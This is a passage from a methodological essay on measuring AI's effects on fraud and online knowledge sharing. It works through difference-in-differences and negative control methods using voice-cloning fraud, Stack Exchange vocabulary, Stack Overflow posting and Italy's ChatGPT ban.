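That absence deserves more weight for some crimes than for others. Hughes and colleagues argue that if a new tool worked well, forum members would soon be selling guides and services for it, as they did with earlier tools. This is persuasive for small-time hackers, who learn and shop on the forums, but less so for organised fraud gangs, who have less need to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a series of reports on accounts the company has banned, describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that drew victims into fake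 investments. So a crime that forum users never discuss in connection with AI could still be heavily exposed to AI.

The volume of discussion can also be misleading. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think people may have stopped asking how to do it because the methods worked. Anyone using thread counts to date the uptake of AI might conclude instead that spammers had stopped using it.

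AI can also affect a crime by changing how its potential victims behave. Forum users complained that many potential victims of romance scams now talked to chatbots instead, and that people had grown warier of anything that looked automated. Either change would reduce romance fraud, while AI-written messages and fake photographs would increase it. The subscription site OnlyFans was also drawing victims away, for reasons mostly unrelated to AI. Romance fraud is therefore a poor control for almost any AI capability, because two large and opposite effects could leave the total flat.

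### Five candidates for the voice-cloning example

A researcher studying impostor fraud could compare it with any of several other crimes in the same country. The table shows how well five of them meet the four conditions for a valid comparison.

| Crime | Unaffected by voice cloning? | Free of switching? | Same outside shocks? | Same reporting and recording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-message phishing | Mostly, unless a cloned call follows the text | No, the same gangs can do both | Most of them, including chatbots and leaked phone numbers | Largely, with similar victims using the same form |
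| Doorstep fraud | Mostly, though a cloned voice could vouch for the visitor | Probably, apart from a few offenders | Hard times and an ageing population, but not call blocking | Partly, as its victims may be less likely to report online |
| Cheque fraud | Mostly, unless a cloned voice approves the payment | Unclear, as gangs may use the same bank accounts for both | Hard times and stricter bank checks, but people also write fewer cheques | Partly, as banks find many of the cases |
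| Burglary | Yes | Very probably | Hard times and little else | No, many victims report for the insurance |
| Shoplifting | Yes | Very probably | Hard times and food prices | No, shops decide whether to report |

The crimes near the top resemble impostor fraud and are affected by most of the same shocks, but voice cloning is more likely to change them. Voice cloning does not affect the crimes at the bottom, but they have little in common with impostor fraud except that both respond to the state of the economy.

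Suppose that in the year after voice cloning arrived, impostor fraud rose from 1,000 reports a month to 1,500. Over the same year, text-message phishing rose by 35%, doorstep fraud by 20% (as before), cheque fraud by 10%, and burglary and shoplifting by 5% each. The estimated effect of voice cloning is then 150 reports a month if the comparison is text-message phishing, 300 if it is doorstep fraud, 400 if it is cheque fraud, and 450 if it is burglary or shoplifting.

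Suppose that chatbots, leaked phone numbers and hard times would have raised impostor fraud by 30% even without voice cloning. The true effect of voice cloning is then 200 reports. Text-message phishing would also have risen by 30%, but it rose by 35% because some gangs followed their texts with cloned calls and caught more victims. Using phishing as the comparison therefore gives an estimate of 150, which is 50 too low. Using burglary gives an estimate that is 250 too high, even though voice cloning had no effect on burglary.

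A closely related crime that is slightly contaminated can be a much better comparison than an uncontaminated but distant one. Averaging all five estimates doesn't help much either. It gives 350, because the three crimes that share least with impostor fraud together get more weight than the one that shares most. Before trusting the text-message estimate, though, a researcher would want evidence that the contamination is slight, such as a sample of case files showing how often a call followed the text.

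Text-message phishing would not work as a control for generative AI as a whole, because generative AI can help with it too. OpenAI found that one group had used ChatGPT to write text messages, which it then sent in bulk to American phone numbers. In a study of voice cloning, this is an advantage. Phone impostors also get help with writing, so comparing the two crimes helps separate the effect of voice cloning from the effect of that help.

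### Offenders who switch

Criminologists call it displacement when offenders respond to a change by moving to another place, time or type of crime. Scammers seem to move between types of scam often. OpenAI says its investigators "routinely observe actors moving between scam types", or combining several techniques in one operation. But its evidence comes only from scammers who used ChatGPT and were caught, and it gives no rate, so we can't tell from it how many would have switched without AI. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found that some people who ran romance scams had moved into automation work for the agencies that manage OnlyFans accounts, a move that would reduce romance scams without increasing another type of crime.

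Criminals can switch most easily between crimes that require the same skills and resources. The thieves who seem to have moved from darkened streets to lit ones nearby needed no new skills. A gang that switches from scam texts to scam calls can keep its list of numbers and the bank accounts that receive the money. A burglar who wanted to pose as someone else on the phone would have to get both and learn to sound convincing.

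Suppose voice cloning affected text-message phishing only by drawing gangs away from it. Text-message phishing rose from 2,000 reports a month to 2,700, but would have reached 2,800 if 100 frauds a month had not moved to phone calls. Without voice cloning, it would have grown by 40%, and impostor fraud, growing at the same rate, would have reached 1,400 reports a month. The true effect on impostor fraud is then 100 reports a month, not 150. All 100 replaced text-message frauds, so voice cloning did not increase the combined total.

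One remedy is to treat both crimes as a single target. Together they rose from 3,000 reports a month to 4,200, and a gang that moves from one to the other doesn't change the sum. The control then has to be a crime outside the pair, such as doorstep fraud, which shares fewer shocks with them. Reporting estimates for calls alone and for calls and texts together is therefore sensible. If voice cloning appears to have a large effect on calls but almost none on the total, switching is a likely reason.

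Monthly figures can also help show whether criminals are switching from texts to calls. If they are, growth in text-message phishing should slow just as impostor fraud takes off, whereas a wave of leaked phone numbers should raise both. The test fails if switching and a leak happen together, and growth in text-message phishing won't slow if gangs add calls without giving up texts.

### New reporting systems and AI labels

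Fraud statistics depend heavily on how easily victims can report. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the national service Report Fraud has replaced Action Fraud, while burglary victims still go to their local police. The City of London Police, which runs the service, reports that the average time to review cases and update victims fell from 37 days to five in the first half of 2026. People who expect a quick answer have more reason to report, so recorded fraud could rise even if the amount of fraud stayed the same.

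If a new reporting service leads more fraud victims to contact the police, subtracting the change in burglary would leave that rise in the estimate. Subtracting another fraud reported through the same service could remove it, provided that the service encouraged both groups of victims equally. This is doubtful for doorstep fraud if many of its victims are older people who would rather phone the local police station than fill in a form. A researcher can drop the months around the changeover, or allow for a separate jump in reports of each crime on that date. If the changeover coincides with the arrival of the capability, neither method can separate their effects. A survey that asks a random sample of people whether anyone has defrauded them would be a better source, because it doesn't depend on who contacts the police.

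Counts of AI-assisted fraud based on victims' reports measure what victims notice as well as what criminals do. Report Fraud received 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up 395% from 193 the year before. If there had been 9,650 AI-assisted frauds in each year, and victims had recognised the AI in 2% of them in the first year and 9.9% in the second, the police would have recorded almost exactly these totals. News reports about cloned voices or a new question on the form could produce such a change.

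Fraud without an AI label also cannot serve as the control for fraud with one. As victims learn to recognise cloned voices, they report some cases as AI fraud that they would previously have reported as ordinary fraud. This lowers the control count and raises the target count even if the amount of fraud stays the same, and a difference-in-differences estimate would include both changes in the effect of AI.

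Reported losses in the AI-labelled cases rose even faster than the number of reports, from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, so the average loss per report rose from about £6,200 to £10,000. Growing awareness would not obviously raise the average loss, so the frauds themselves may have changed. A few very large cases could also have raised the average, especially as investment fraud, often with fake videos of celebrities recommending a scheme, made up the largest share of the labelled reports.

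## Negative control outcomes

To check whether a new online form has pushed up recorded phone fraud, a researcher can repeat the whole analysis on a crime that the form would affect but voice cloning would not. Fake prize calls are a reasonable candidate. In these calls, a stranger tells the victim they have won a lottery and must pay a fee to collect the money. The caller has no familiar voice to imitate, but victims report the crime on the same form. If recorded prize calls also grew faster than doorstep fraud, something besides voice cloning was probably pushing up recorded phone fraud.

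Used this way, prize calls are a negative control outcome. According to Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen popularised the term in epidemiology in 2010. They took the idea from laboratories, where experimenters leave out a key ingredient and check that the effect disappears. Their definition has two conditions. The exposure must not affect the control outcome, and the control outcome must share the target's sources of bias. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *A Confounding Bridge Approach for Double Negative Control Inference on Causal Effects*, write this as

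W ⊥ X | U, where W depends on U.

X is the exposure (here, voice cloning), W is the negative control outcome (here, prize calls) and U is an unmeasured confounder. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Voice cloning and prize calls must be unrelated once we hold the confounder fixed, but the confounder must affect prize calls.

Whether an outcome qualifies therefore depends on the suspected confounder. For example, burglary could reveal the effect of hard times but not the effect of the online form.

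### A test that should find nothing

The simplest use of a negative control outcome is as a test, as in a study that Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen describe. Trichopoulos and colleagues found that deaths from heart disease rose for some days after a 1981 earthquake in Athens, and they suspected acute stress. They also checked cancer deaths, which stress is unlikely to cause that quickly, and found no increase. If the earthquake had only changed how promptly doctors recorded deaths, cancer deaths would probably have risen as well.

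In rural southern India, Khush and colleagues found slightly more diarrhoea among children whose water contained more *E. coli*. But coughs and congestion, which *E. coli* is unlikely to cause, were also more common among these children, by a similar amount. At least part of the link with diarrhoea therefore seems to come from something else, perhaps poverty.

Suppose prize calls rose by 27%, from 500 reports a month to 637, while doorstep fraud rose by 20%. The analysis that gave an effect of 0.223 log points for impostor fraud would then give 0.06 for prize calls. Voice cloning should not have affected prize calls, so the 0.06 is a reason to doubt that cloning caused the whole 0.223.

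The 0.06 is not proof of confounding in the target, because voice cloning may also have affected prize calls. For example, gangs could clone a television presenter's voice to announce the prize. The 0.06 could also come from a problem that only prize calls have, such as a documentary that prompted their victims to come forward. *Negative controls*, a review of the technique's caveats, notes that bias in the control need not mean confounding in the target, and that the reverse inference can fail too. Measurement error or missing data can also produce an association where none should exist.

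A result of zero is just as easy to misread. If prize calls had grown by exactly 20%, but with a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval would run from about −0.20 to 0.20, so confounding could still account for most of the 0.223. A precise zero would be stronger evidence against confounding, but only from factors that affect prize calls. It would not rule out confounding from a bank campaign urging customers to report callers who pose as bank staff.

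Two biases can also cancel in the control. Suppose the form raised reports of prize calls by 0.06 and blocking spoofed numbers lowered them by the same amount. If impostors mostly call from genuine numbers, blocking would barely affect reports of impostor fraud, and the form would still bias that estimate by 0.06.

Bots and colleagues add that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that shrink an effect towards zero. If police often file impostor fraud under the wrong heading, a real effect will look smaller, but a zero effect will stay at zero. A positive control, an outcome on which the exposure has a known effect, may work better. If the analysis failed to find that effect, the data would be too poor to trust.

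Before looking at the results, researchers should decide which bias they are testing for, which direction they expect it to take and how close to zero counts as a null result. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of those papers, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share that bias with the target. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether a null result is reassuring.

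Using several controls doesn't necessarily make the bias clear. If prize calls suggest an upward bias and another crime suggests a downward one, the average of the two estimates may be close to zero even though neither estimate is. As one remedy, Bots and colleagues mention ranking the controls beforehand by how well they are likely to meet the assumptions.

### Correcting the estimate

A researcher who trusts prize calls as a negative control can also subtract their 0.06 from the 0.223 for impostor fraud. That leaves 0.163 log points, or about 226 extra reports a month instead of 300. Comparing impostor fraud directly with prize calls gives the same estimate, because the researcher subtracted doorstep fraud from both crimes and it cancels out.

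Subtraction requires more than the test did. For the test, the confounder only has to affect both crimes. For the correction, it has to affect them by the same amount. Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, in *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences*, call this additive equi-confounding:

E[Y₂(0) | D = 1] − E[Y₂(0) | D = 0] = E[N | D = 1] − E[N | D = 0].

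N is the negative control outcome, and D is 1 for the group the capability reached and 0 for the other group. The left side is how far apart the groups would have been on the target outcome without the capability. The right side is how far apart they are on N. The capability can't have caused any of that gap, so all of it is bias.

Let N be the target's level before the capability was released, Y₁(0). This level is a good negative control because the release can't affect it and many of the same confounders were already present. Substituting Y₁(0) for N and rearranging gives the equation for parallel trends. Difference-in-differences is therefore a negative control correction that assumes the bias is the same before and after the release.

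Medical researchers have combined negative control outcomes with difference-in-differences analysis to study treatments that reach everyone at once, as a general AI release does. Newsome, Daniel and colleagues (2021), in *Using Negative Control Outcomes and Difference-in-Differences Analysis to Estimate Treatment Effects*, studied ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, in a cohort where every patient received it. They compared these patients' outcomes with those of patients with other genotypes and with those from earlier years, and used negative control outcomes to look for bias in both comparisons.

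### When the outcomes have different scales

Assuming equal bias makes little sense when the outcomes have different units. Sofer and colleagues faced this problem when they studied whether four weeks of exposure to black carbon, an air pollutant, raises fibrinogen, a marker of inflammation in the blood. Their negative control was body mass index, which hardly changes in four weeks. Using 1,727 complete records from a study of American veterans, they first subtracted the estimate for body mass index directly from the estimate for fibrinogen, with both outcomes in logarithms. This barely changed the fibrinogen estimate, because the two logarithms were still on different scales.

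Their solution is to assume that confounding shifts both outcomes equally in rank instead of in amount. Suppose the typical exposed person has a body mass index at the 60th percentile of the unexposed group. Pollution did not cause that shift from the 50th percentile, so confounding did. Sofer and colleagues assume that confounding would also have put the typical exposed person at the 60th percentile for fibrinogen, and look up the fibrinogen level at that percentile. The method requires each outcome to move in one direction as its confounder increases, and the exposed group's values of the control to fall within the unexposed group's range.

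If the two outcomes have distributions of the same shape and constant variance, the method reduces to

effect = b_Y − (s_Y / s_N) × b_N.

Here b_Y and b_N are the uncorrected estimates for the target and the control, and s_Y and s_N are the standard deviations of the two outcomes without exposure, after adjusting for measured covariates. If the standard deviation for impostor fraud were 1.5 times that for prize calls, the correction would be 0.09 rather than 0.06, and the effect would be 0.133 log points, or about 187 extra reports.

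In the pollution study, some corrected estimates were no longer statistically significant. However, every corrected estimate's confidence interval contained the uncorrected estimate, so body mass index gave no significant evidence of confounding.

The scale factor can be misleading when the control is a rare crime. Small counts fluctuate randomly from month to month, which makes s_N larger and the correction smaller, even though this noise is unrelated to how strongly the confounder affects either crime.

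### Controls that are only roughly right

Few crimes meet these conditions exactly. Rohde and Hazlett, who call negative controls "placebos", let researchers state how wrong the control might be and then calculate the consequences. In the notation above, their formula is

effect = b_Y − m × (b_N − d).

The number d is the capability's own effect on the control, which is zero for a perfect placebo. The number m is the bias in the target divided by the bias in the control. Simple subtraction assumes that d is exactly 0 and m is exactly 1. The researcher instead argues for a range for each, as with Rambachan and Roth's bounds, but bases the argument on confounding rather than past trends.

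The table shows the extra reports of impostor fraud a month for several values, leaving out sampling error.

| Confounding of impostor fraud relative to prize calls (m) | Voice cloning reduced prize calls (d = −0.04) | No effect on prize calls (d = 0) | Voice cloning increased prize calls (d = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as strong (0.5) | 238 | 263 | 276 |
| Equal (1) | 174 | 226 | 251 |
| Twice as strong (2) | 34 | 147 | 200 |

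The lowest figure assumes substitution, meaning that voice cloning drew gangs away from prize calls. In that case, the observed 0.06 understates the true confounding of 0.10. Ruling out substitution would narrow the range from 34–276 to 147–276. If voice cloning had no effect on prize calls, confounding would have to be about 3.7 times as strong for impostor fraud as for prize calls to explain the whole estimate.

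When the outcomes have different scales, Rohde and Hazlett split m into the ratio of standard deviations and a second number, k, which compares the strength of confounding after rescaling. They tried this on an American job-training scheme from the 1970s. In a randomised experiment, the scheme raised participants' 1978 earnings by $1,671, after adjustment for measured differences. When they replaced the experiment's control group with people from a general survey, an ordinary regression gave an estimated loss of more than $5,000.

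Rohde and Hazlett then used earnings in 1975, before the training, as the placebo. Because earnings tend to dip just before people enrol, confounding should have been stronger in 1975 than in 1978. They therefore assumed k was between 0.5 and 1, which gave an effect between −$1,249 and +$3,428. That range is too wide to show that the training worked, but it contains the experimental estimate, whereas the regression estimate was far from the experimental one.

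Ordinary difference-in-differences gave $2,087, which is fairly close, but partly by luck. The experiment implies that k was 0.81, and earnings had become 1.17 times as variable by 1978. The product of these two numbers is m, which is 0.95, close to the value of 1 that difference-in-differences assumes.

Rohde and Hazlett's other example concerns births during Brazil's Zika epidemic. In 2016, the hard-hit state of Pernambuco had 3.4 more births per 1,000 people than Rio Grande do Sul, which had reported no cases. Using the 2014 birth rate as the placebo, they found that Zika reduced births if k was above about 0.7. Anyone who thinks Zika did not reduce births would have to argue that confounding had become at least 30% weaker in two years. That is much easier to debate than whether the trends were parallel.

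### Calibration with many controls

A researcher with dozens of negative controls can measure how wrong the whole method tends to be. Schuemie and colleagues developed this approach, called calibration, for drug-safety studies. For voice cloning, it would work as follows:

1. List many crimes that voice cloning can't affect.
2. Estimate the "effect" of voice cloning on each, using the same data source, start date and model as for impostor fraud. The true answer is always zero.
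3. Fit a normal distribution to these estimates, allowing for the sampling error in each. Its mean is the method's average bias, and its standard deviation shows how much the bias varies between crimes.
4. Compare the estimate for impostor fraud with this distribution instead of with zero.

Suppose the estimate of 0.223 for impostor fraud has a standard error of 0.05. The usual test divides one by the other:

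z = 0.223 / 0.05 ≈ 4.5.

Random error alone would produce a z this far from zero about once in 120,000 studies. Now suppose that the control estimates centre on 0.06, with a spread of 0.08. The calibrated version is

z = (0.223 − 0.06) / √(0.05² + 0.08²) = 0.163 / 0.094 ≈ 1.7,

with a p-value of about 0.08. By the usual standard of 0.05, the effect is no longer statistically significant.

Most of the drop in z comes from the spread of the biases. Subtracting the average bias alone would have left z at about 3.3, while including the spread alone would have cut it to about 2.4. More data on impostor fraud would not raise z much. Even if the standard error of the fraud estimate fell to zero, z would reach only 0.163 / 0.08, or about 2.0, because we still wouldn't know whether the bias for this crime is above or below average.

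Calibration reduces false alarms but also makes the test more likely to miss real effects. If the true effect were 0.163, the calibrated test would detect it only about 41% of the time, so a p-value of 0.08 is not evidence that voice cloning is harmless.

The original work on calibrating p-values used 37 negative controls in one application and 67 in another, but police files may contain far fewer. With ten crimes as controls, the estimated average bias of 0.06 would have a standard error of about 0.025, and the spread of the biases would be even harder to estimate. If the same shocks affect several of the crimes, the ten provide less information than ten independent ones would.

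The choice of crimes matters as much as the number. Schuemie's method doesn't require each control to share the target's biases, but the set as a whole must represent them. Thirty property crimes, for example, wouldn't show how a form for reporting phone fraud affects the number of reports. Bots and colleagues warn that calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when this assumption fails. Calibrating a confidence interval takes another step, because the bias might differ when the true effect isn't zero. Researchers create artificial outcomes with known effects, for instance by doubling the cases of a negative control, and check how well the method recovers those effects.

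A set of negative controls can also help researchers choose between methods. *Evaluating the Impact of Instrumental Variables in Propensity Score Models* (Tian, Pratt and colleagues, 2024) compared 20,474 people starting the blood thinner dabigatran with 56,648 starting an older one, warfarin, on 49 outcomes where the drugs should not differ. Without adjustment, the estimates centred on −0.173 on a log scale, with a spread of 0.229, so dabigatran seemed to cut the risk of unrelated conditions by about 16% on average. Matching patients using a model that drew on all the recorded diagnoses, drugs and procedures moved the centre to −0.013 and reduced the spread to 0.028.

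A model that used only the covariates linked to the main outcome, bleeding, did best in simulations where every confounder was measured. On the real negative controls, it did worst of the adjusted models, with estimates centred on −0.089. Similarly, a fraud researcher could try several designs on the unaffected crimes and choose the one whose estimates are closest to zero before looking at impostor fraud.

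### Chatbot vocabulary on Stack Exchange

Text provides far more potential controls than police files do, because every ordinary word can be one. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, used ordinary words as controls when looking for signs of AI writing on the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. The data cover 3.8 million answers on 170 sites from January 2019 to March 2024. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the results.

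The target was a list of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore". Liu took the list from earlier studies of scientific writing and finalized it before reading any Stack Exchange text. From the second quarter of 2023, these words appeared about 14% more often than expected from their 2019–2022 trend.

ChatGPT became available to users of all these sites at once, so Liu used other words as the comparison instead of other sites. Liu made 1,000 control lists by replacing every word on the target list with a random word of similar frequency. The control list that rose the most was about 7% above its trend, half as much as the target list. The target list's rise ranged from 10% to 21% depending on how Liu fitted the trend and weighted the sites, but it was always larger than that of every control list.

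Random words show how much vocabulary drifts as topics change, but they wouldn't reveal a general turn towards formal writing, which could make words like "furthermore" more common without any AI. Liu therefore built two more lists, one of 14 connectives such as "however" and one of 20 formal adjectives and adverbs such as "significant". With every site weighted equally, use of the words on both lists ended 3% to 6% below trend.

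However, when larger sites counted for more, the connectives rose by up to 10%. This weakens the case against a shift in style, although the rise could also come from contamination, since chatbots may use "however" a lot too. It would be hard to find a control that people use in formal writing but chatbots don't.

Liu also used a placebo date to test the differences between sites. Relative to the control lists, use of the listed words rose by about 29% on the third of sites where people had edited the fewest answers before ChatGPT, and did not rise on the third where they had edited the most. Liu repeated the comparison with December 2021 as a false release date, using only data from before December 2022. For the main measure, the rate of listed words in the text, the difference between sites almost disappeared. For a cruder measure, the share of answers with any listed word, Liu found a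 significant difference in the opposite direction at the false date in one version of the analysis, so that measure is less trustworthy.

The link with editing was also unplanned. It emerged from a screen of 15 site characteristics, but it held up in both halves when Liu split the sites at random.

Nobody recorded who used a chatbot, so Liu can't tell whether people on heavily edited sites used AI less or whether their editing habits hid the signs of it. Some people may also have picked up the words from reading AI text. Many sites announced bans on AI answers in this period, but Liu had no record of which sites did so or when, and so can't tell whether the bans worked.

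The study measures the wording of answers, which doesn't show whether they caused harm. An answer that says "crucial" may be right or wrong, and a programmer who had a chatbot polish a correct answer did no harm. Estimating harm would require rating the accuracy of answers before and after the release. The 14% is still good evidence that the vocabulary changed in a way that ordinary drift does not explain, and AI is the most likely reason.

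### Adding a negative control exposure

A single negative control outcome isn't enough to determine how strongly the confounder affects the target, however large the dataset. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that even the sign of the effect can remain unknown in a simple linear model with normally distributed errors. In the fraud example, the effect of voice cloning is 0.163 if confounding affects impostor fraud and prize calls equally, but −0.077 if it affects impostor fraud five times as strongly, and the data are consistent with both.

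One solution is to add a negative control exposure, which is related to the confounder but doesn't affect the outcome of interest or the negative control outcome. Studies of smoking in pregnancy have used the father's smoking, and studies of air pollution have used pollution on a later day, which can't have caused earlier deaths.

In the simplest case, where effects add up, the pair of controls gives

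effect = b_XY − (b_ZY / b_ZW) × b_XW.

Z is the negative control exposure, and b_ZY is the association between Z and the target Y among cases with the same exposure X. The other terms are defined the same way, except that the associations of X are measured among cases with the same Z. Z is linked to the two outcomes only through the confounder, so the ratio b_ZY / b_ZW measures how strongly the confounder affects the target relative to the control outcome. This ratio is the m that users of Rohde and Hazlett's method have to argue for, but a researcher who has both a negative control exposure and a negative control outcome can estimate it.

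Suppose impostor fraud grew by 20 percentage points more in towns where many residents have recordings of their voice online. These towns may also have more people who are comfortable with online forms. Prize calls, which victims report on the same form as impostor fraud, grew by 8 points more there. The share of households that order groceries online could be the negative control exposure, since it reflects the same comfort with the internet but doesn't provide voice cloners with recordings.

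Suppose that, among towns with the same number of recordings, those with a higher share of online grocery shoppers had 6 points more growth in impostor fraud and 4 points more in prize calls, a ratio of 1.5. If towns with more recordings had 20 points more growth in impostor fraud and 8 points more in prize calls, the effect of having more recordings is 20 − 1.5 × 8, or 8 points. Simple subtraction would have given 12.

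The pair of controls can fail too. If grocery companies leaked customers' phone numbers, online shopping would itself lead to more phone fraud, and the ratio could be wrong. If online shopping were only weakly related to prize calls, the researcher would be dividing by a number close to zero, which would make the result very unstable.

The correction can make a large difference. In Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen's application, a standard analysis linked fine-particle pollution to a significant short-term increase in deaths, but the corrected estimate was closer to zero.

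With at least three candidate controls, researchers can use the data to partly check whether the controls are valid. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, consider controls that are linked to one another, to the exposure and to the target only through one unmeasured confounder. Suppose controls A, B and C have correlations of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 with the confounder, and the exposure has a correlation of 0.4 with it. The correlation between any two of these four variables is then the product of their correlations with the confounder. Multiplying the A–B correlation by the C–exposure correlation gives 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096, and multiplying A–C by B–exposure gives 0.40 × 0.24, which is also 0.096. A clear difference between the two products would mean some other link exists. The test requires a single confounder, or several that act as one,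 which is doubtful when a recession and a new reporting form arrive in the same year.

*Difference-in-Differences using Double Negative Controls and Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Fu and Wang, 2026) combines paired controls with difference-in-differences. The method assumes "latent" parallel trends, meaning that trends need to be parallel only among units with the same values of the unmeasured confounders and the measured covariates. In the fraud example, trends could differ between towns because some towns' residents use online forms more readily, provided that towns whose residents use them equally readily would have had the same trend. Applying the method to voice cloning would require fraud figures for each town and some variation in exposure between towns, and a national total provides neither.

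## Regions, countries and platforms as the comparison

Exposure to an AI tool often differs more between countries than between towns, because companies and governments control access country by country. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, and Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. Change.org, a petition website, gave its AI writing tool to Americans, Britons and Canadians eleven weeks before Australians got it. Voice-cloning software may work in English years before it works in Icelandic. Researchers can use these differences to compare the same outcome with and without the tool.

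But companies and governments seldom withhold access at random. A country cut off from American AI may also be under sanctions, heavily censored or at war. A government might ban voice cloning because impostor fraud has just surged. Surges often fade by themselves, so the ban could appear to cause a fall that would have happened without it. The most useful differences in access have a cause unrelated to the outcome. Italy's data protection authority, for example, objected to how OpenAI collected personal data, which has little to do with how much code Italians write.

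### Stack Overflow and four other sites

Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, studied whether programmers were posting less on Stack Overflow because they could ask ChatGPT instead. Anyone can read an answer on Stack Overflow, while a chat with ChatGPT is private, so a move from one to the other shrinks the stock of public knowledge. Posts on the site, counting both questions and answers, had already fallen from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, or by roughly 7,000 a year. In the six months after ChatGPT's release they fell to about 40,000. That is nearly three years' worth of the earlier decline. (The paper puts it at more than five, which doesn't match its own figures.)

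To find out how much of this fall would have happened anyway, the researchers used four other question-and-answer sites.

| Comparison site | Posts since launch | Why ChatGPT should affect it less | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Stack Overflow | over 900,000 | ChatGPT is officially unavailable in Russia | VPNs and the war in Ukraine |
| Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site | about 300,000 | ChatGPT is officially unavailable in China | VPNs and small size |
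| Mathematics, for university-level questions | 3.5 million | The free ChatGPT was bad at maths | The academic calendar |
| MathOverflow, for research mathematics | 300,000 | The free ChatGPT was bad at maths | Small size |

The published version, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), fits this regression to the weekly counts from January 2022 to May 2023:

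ln(Postsₚₜ) = αₚ + λₜ + β × Treatedₚₜ + error.

Postsₚₜ is the number of posts on site p in week t. αₚ accounts for permanent differences in size between the sites, and λₜ accounts for anything that affected all five equally in a given week. Treatedₚₜ is 1 for Stack Overflow from the week of ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise. With only one treated site, β is the change in Stack Overflow's average log posts minus the unweighted average of the changes on the other four.

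The estimate is −0.163, a fall of 15%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 24%. The 2023 preprint used data from 2019 onwards and found −0.170, or 15.6%. Both figures are averages over about six months in which ChatGPT use was growing. In separate weekly estimates, the fall became substantial about eight weeks after the release and levelled off at around 25% by the end of April 2023. If 40,000 posts a week is 25% below the counterfactual, Stack Overflow would have had about 53,000 without ChatGPT. ChatGPT would then account for about 13,000 of the 20,000 lost posts, and the rest would have been lost anyway.

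The preprint's regression also gives each site its own linear trend. This matters because Stack Overflow was already losing about 11% of its posts a year. Without the trends, that decline alone would have produced a false effect of about −0.08, half of the estimate, if posting on the other sites had been flat. The published version instead tries trends based on how each site's posting had changed before the release, which are less likely to absorb a gradual effect, and the estimate barely changes.

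### Testing the four sites

The Russian and Chinese sites are useful only if the official barriers kept people away from ChatGPT. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) gives reason to doubt that they did. It estimated how many scientific preprints from countries with and without legal access contained text written with ChatGPT. Use was at first no lower in the countries without access, and later became substantially higher. More than 80% of the preprints from those countries came from China. Scientists who write in English as a second language have an unusually strong reason to use a chatbot, so the finding may not carry over to people asking programming questions in Chinese. But programmers are at least as able as scientists to set up a VPN, which disguises the country they are connecting from.

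If Russian and Chinese users were also leaving their own sites for ChatGPT, the 15% is too small, so Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% a lower bound. That is right if this contamination is the only fault, but the war in Ukraine could have made the estimate too large. Russia invaded in February 2022, so nearly the whole "before" period in the published version is wartime. If the invasion disrupted Russian programmers' posting in 2022 and it had partly recovered by 2023, the recovery would make Stack Overflow's fall look larger. Each comparison site has a weight of one quarter, so an unrelated rise of 0.20 log points on the Russian site would add 0.05 to the estimated fall, almost a third of its size. The preprint's longer window reduces this problem because it includes three years of data from before the invasion.

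Equal weighting also gives MathOverflow as much influence as Mathematics, which has about twelve times as many posts. The main risk is that a few busy contributors or one policy change can shift a small site's posting for months. Random noise is a smaller concern. A site with 400 posts a week would vary by about 5% from week to week by chance, but its average over 25 weeks would vary by only about 1%.

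The maths sites have a different weakness because students post on them. The "after" period runs from December to May and is mostly term time, while the "before" period includes the summer holidays. If students ask more maths questions in term, posts on these sites would rise in the "after" period for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT, again exaggerating Stack Overflow's fall. The term λₜ doesn't remove a seasonal pattern that only some of the sites have. Comparing each week with the same week a year earlier would remove most of it.

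The result holds when the researchers drop the Russian and Chinese sites and use only the maths sites as the comparison, so neither the war nor VPNs can be the whole explanation. The researchers declined to extend the analysis past May 2023, because chatbots had since improved at maths and good models had become available in Russia and China.

Within a week of the release, Stack Overflow alone banned answers written by ChatGPT. If moderators deleted such answers, or the ban put off some contributors, posts would fall even if no programmer preferred ChatGPT. The 15% fall would still be an effect of ChatGPT's release, but people taking their questions elsewhere would not explain all of it. The separate estimate for questions is a 10% fall, which is not significant at the 5% level.

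### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority announced its ban on ChatGPT on Friday 31 March 2023 and lifted it about four weeks later. Programmers in Italy lost official access overnight, while those in neighbouring countries kept it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in the first two working days of the ban. That was half the average of 2.4%, and the rate then recovered.

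The study also included what amounts to a negative control outcome. ChatGPT can't help a user add a colleague to a project or make a project public, and the ban had no visible effect on these actions. But the main result is fragile. Its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 9% to a fall of about 91%, and it was the only significant result among the eight for those two days (four measures of activity in each of two groups of users). If the eight tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

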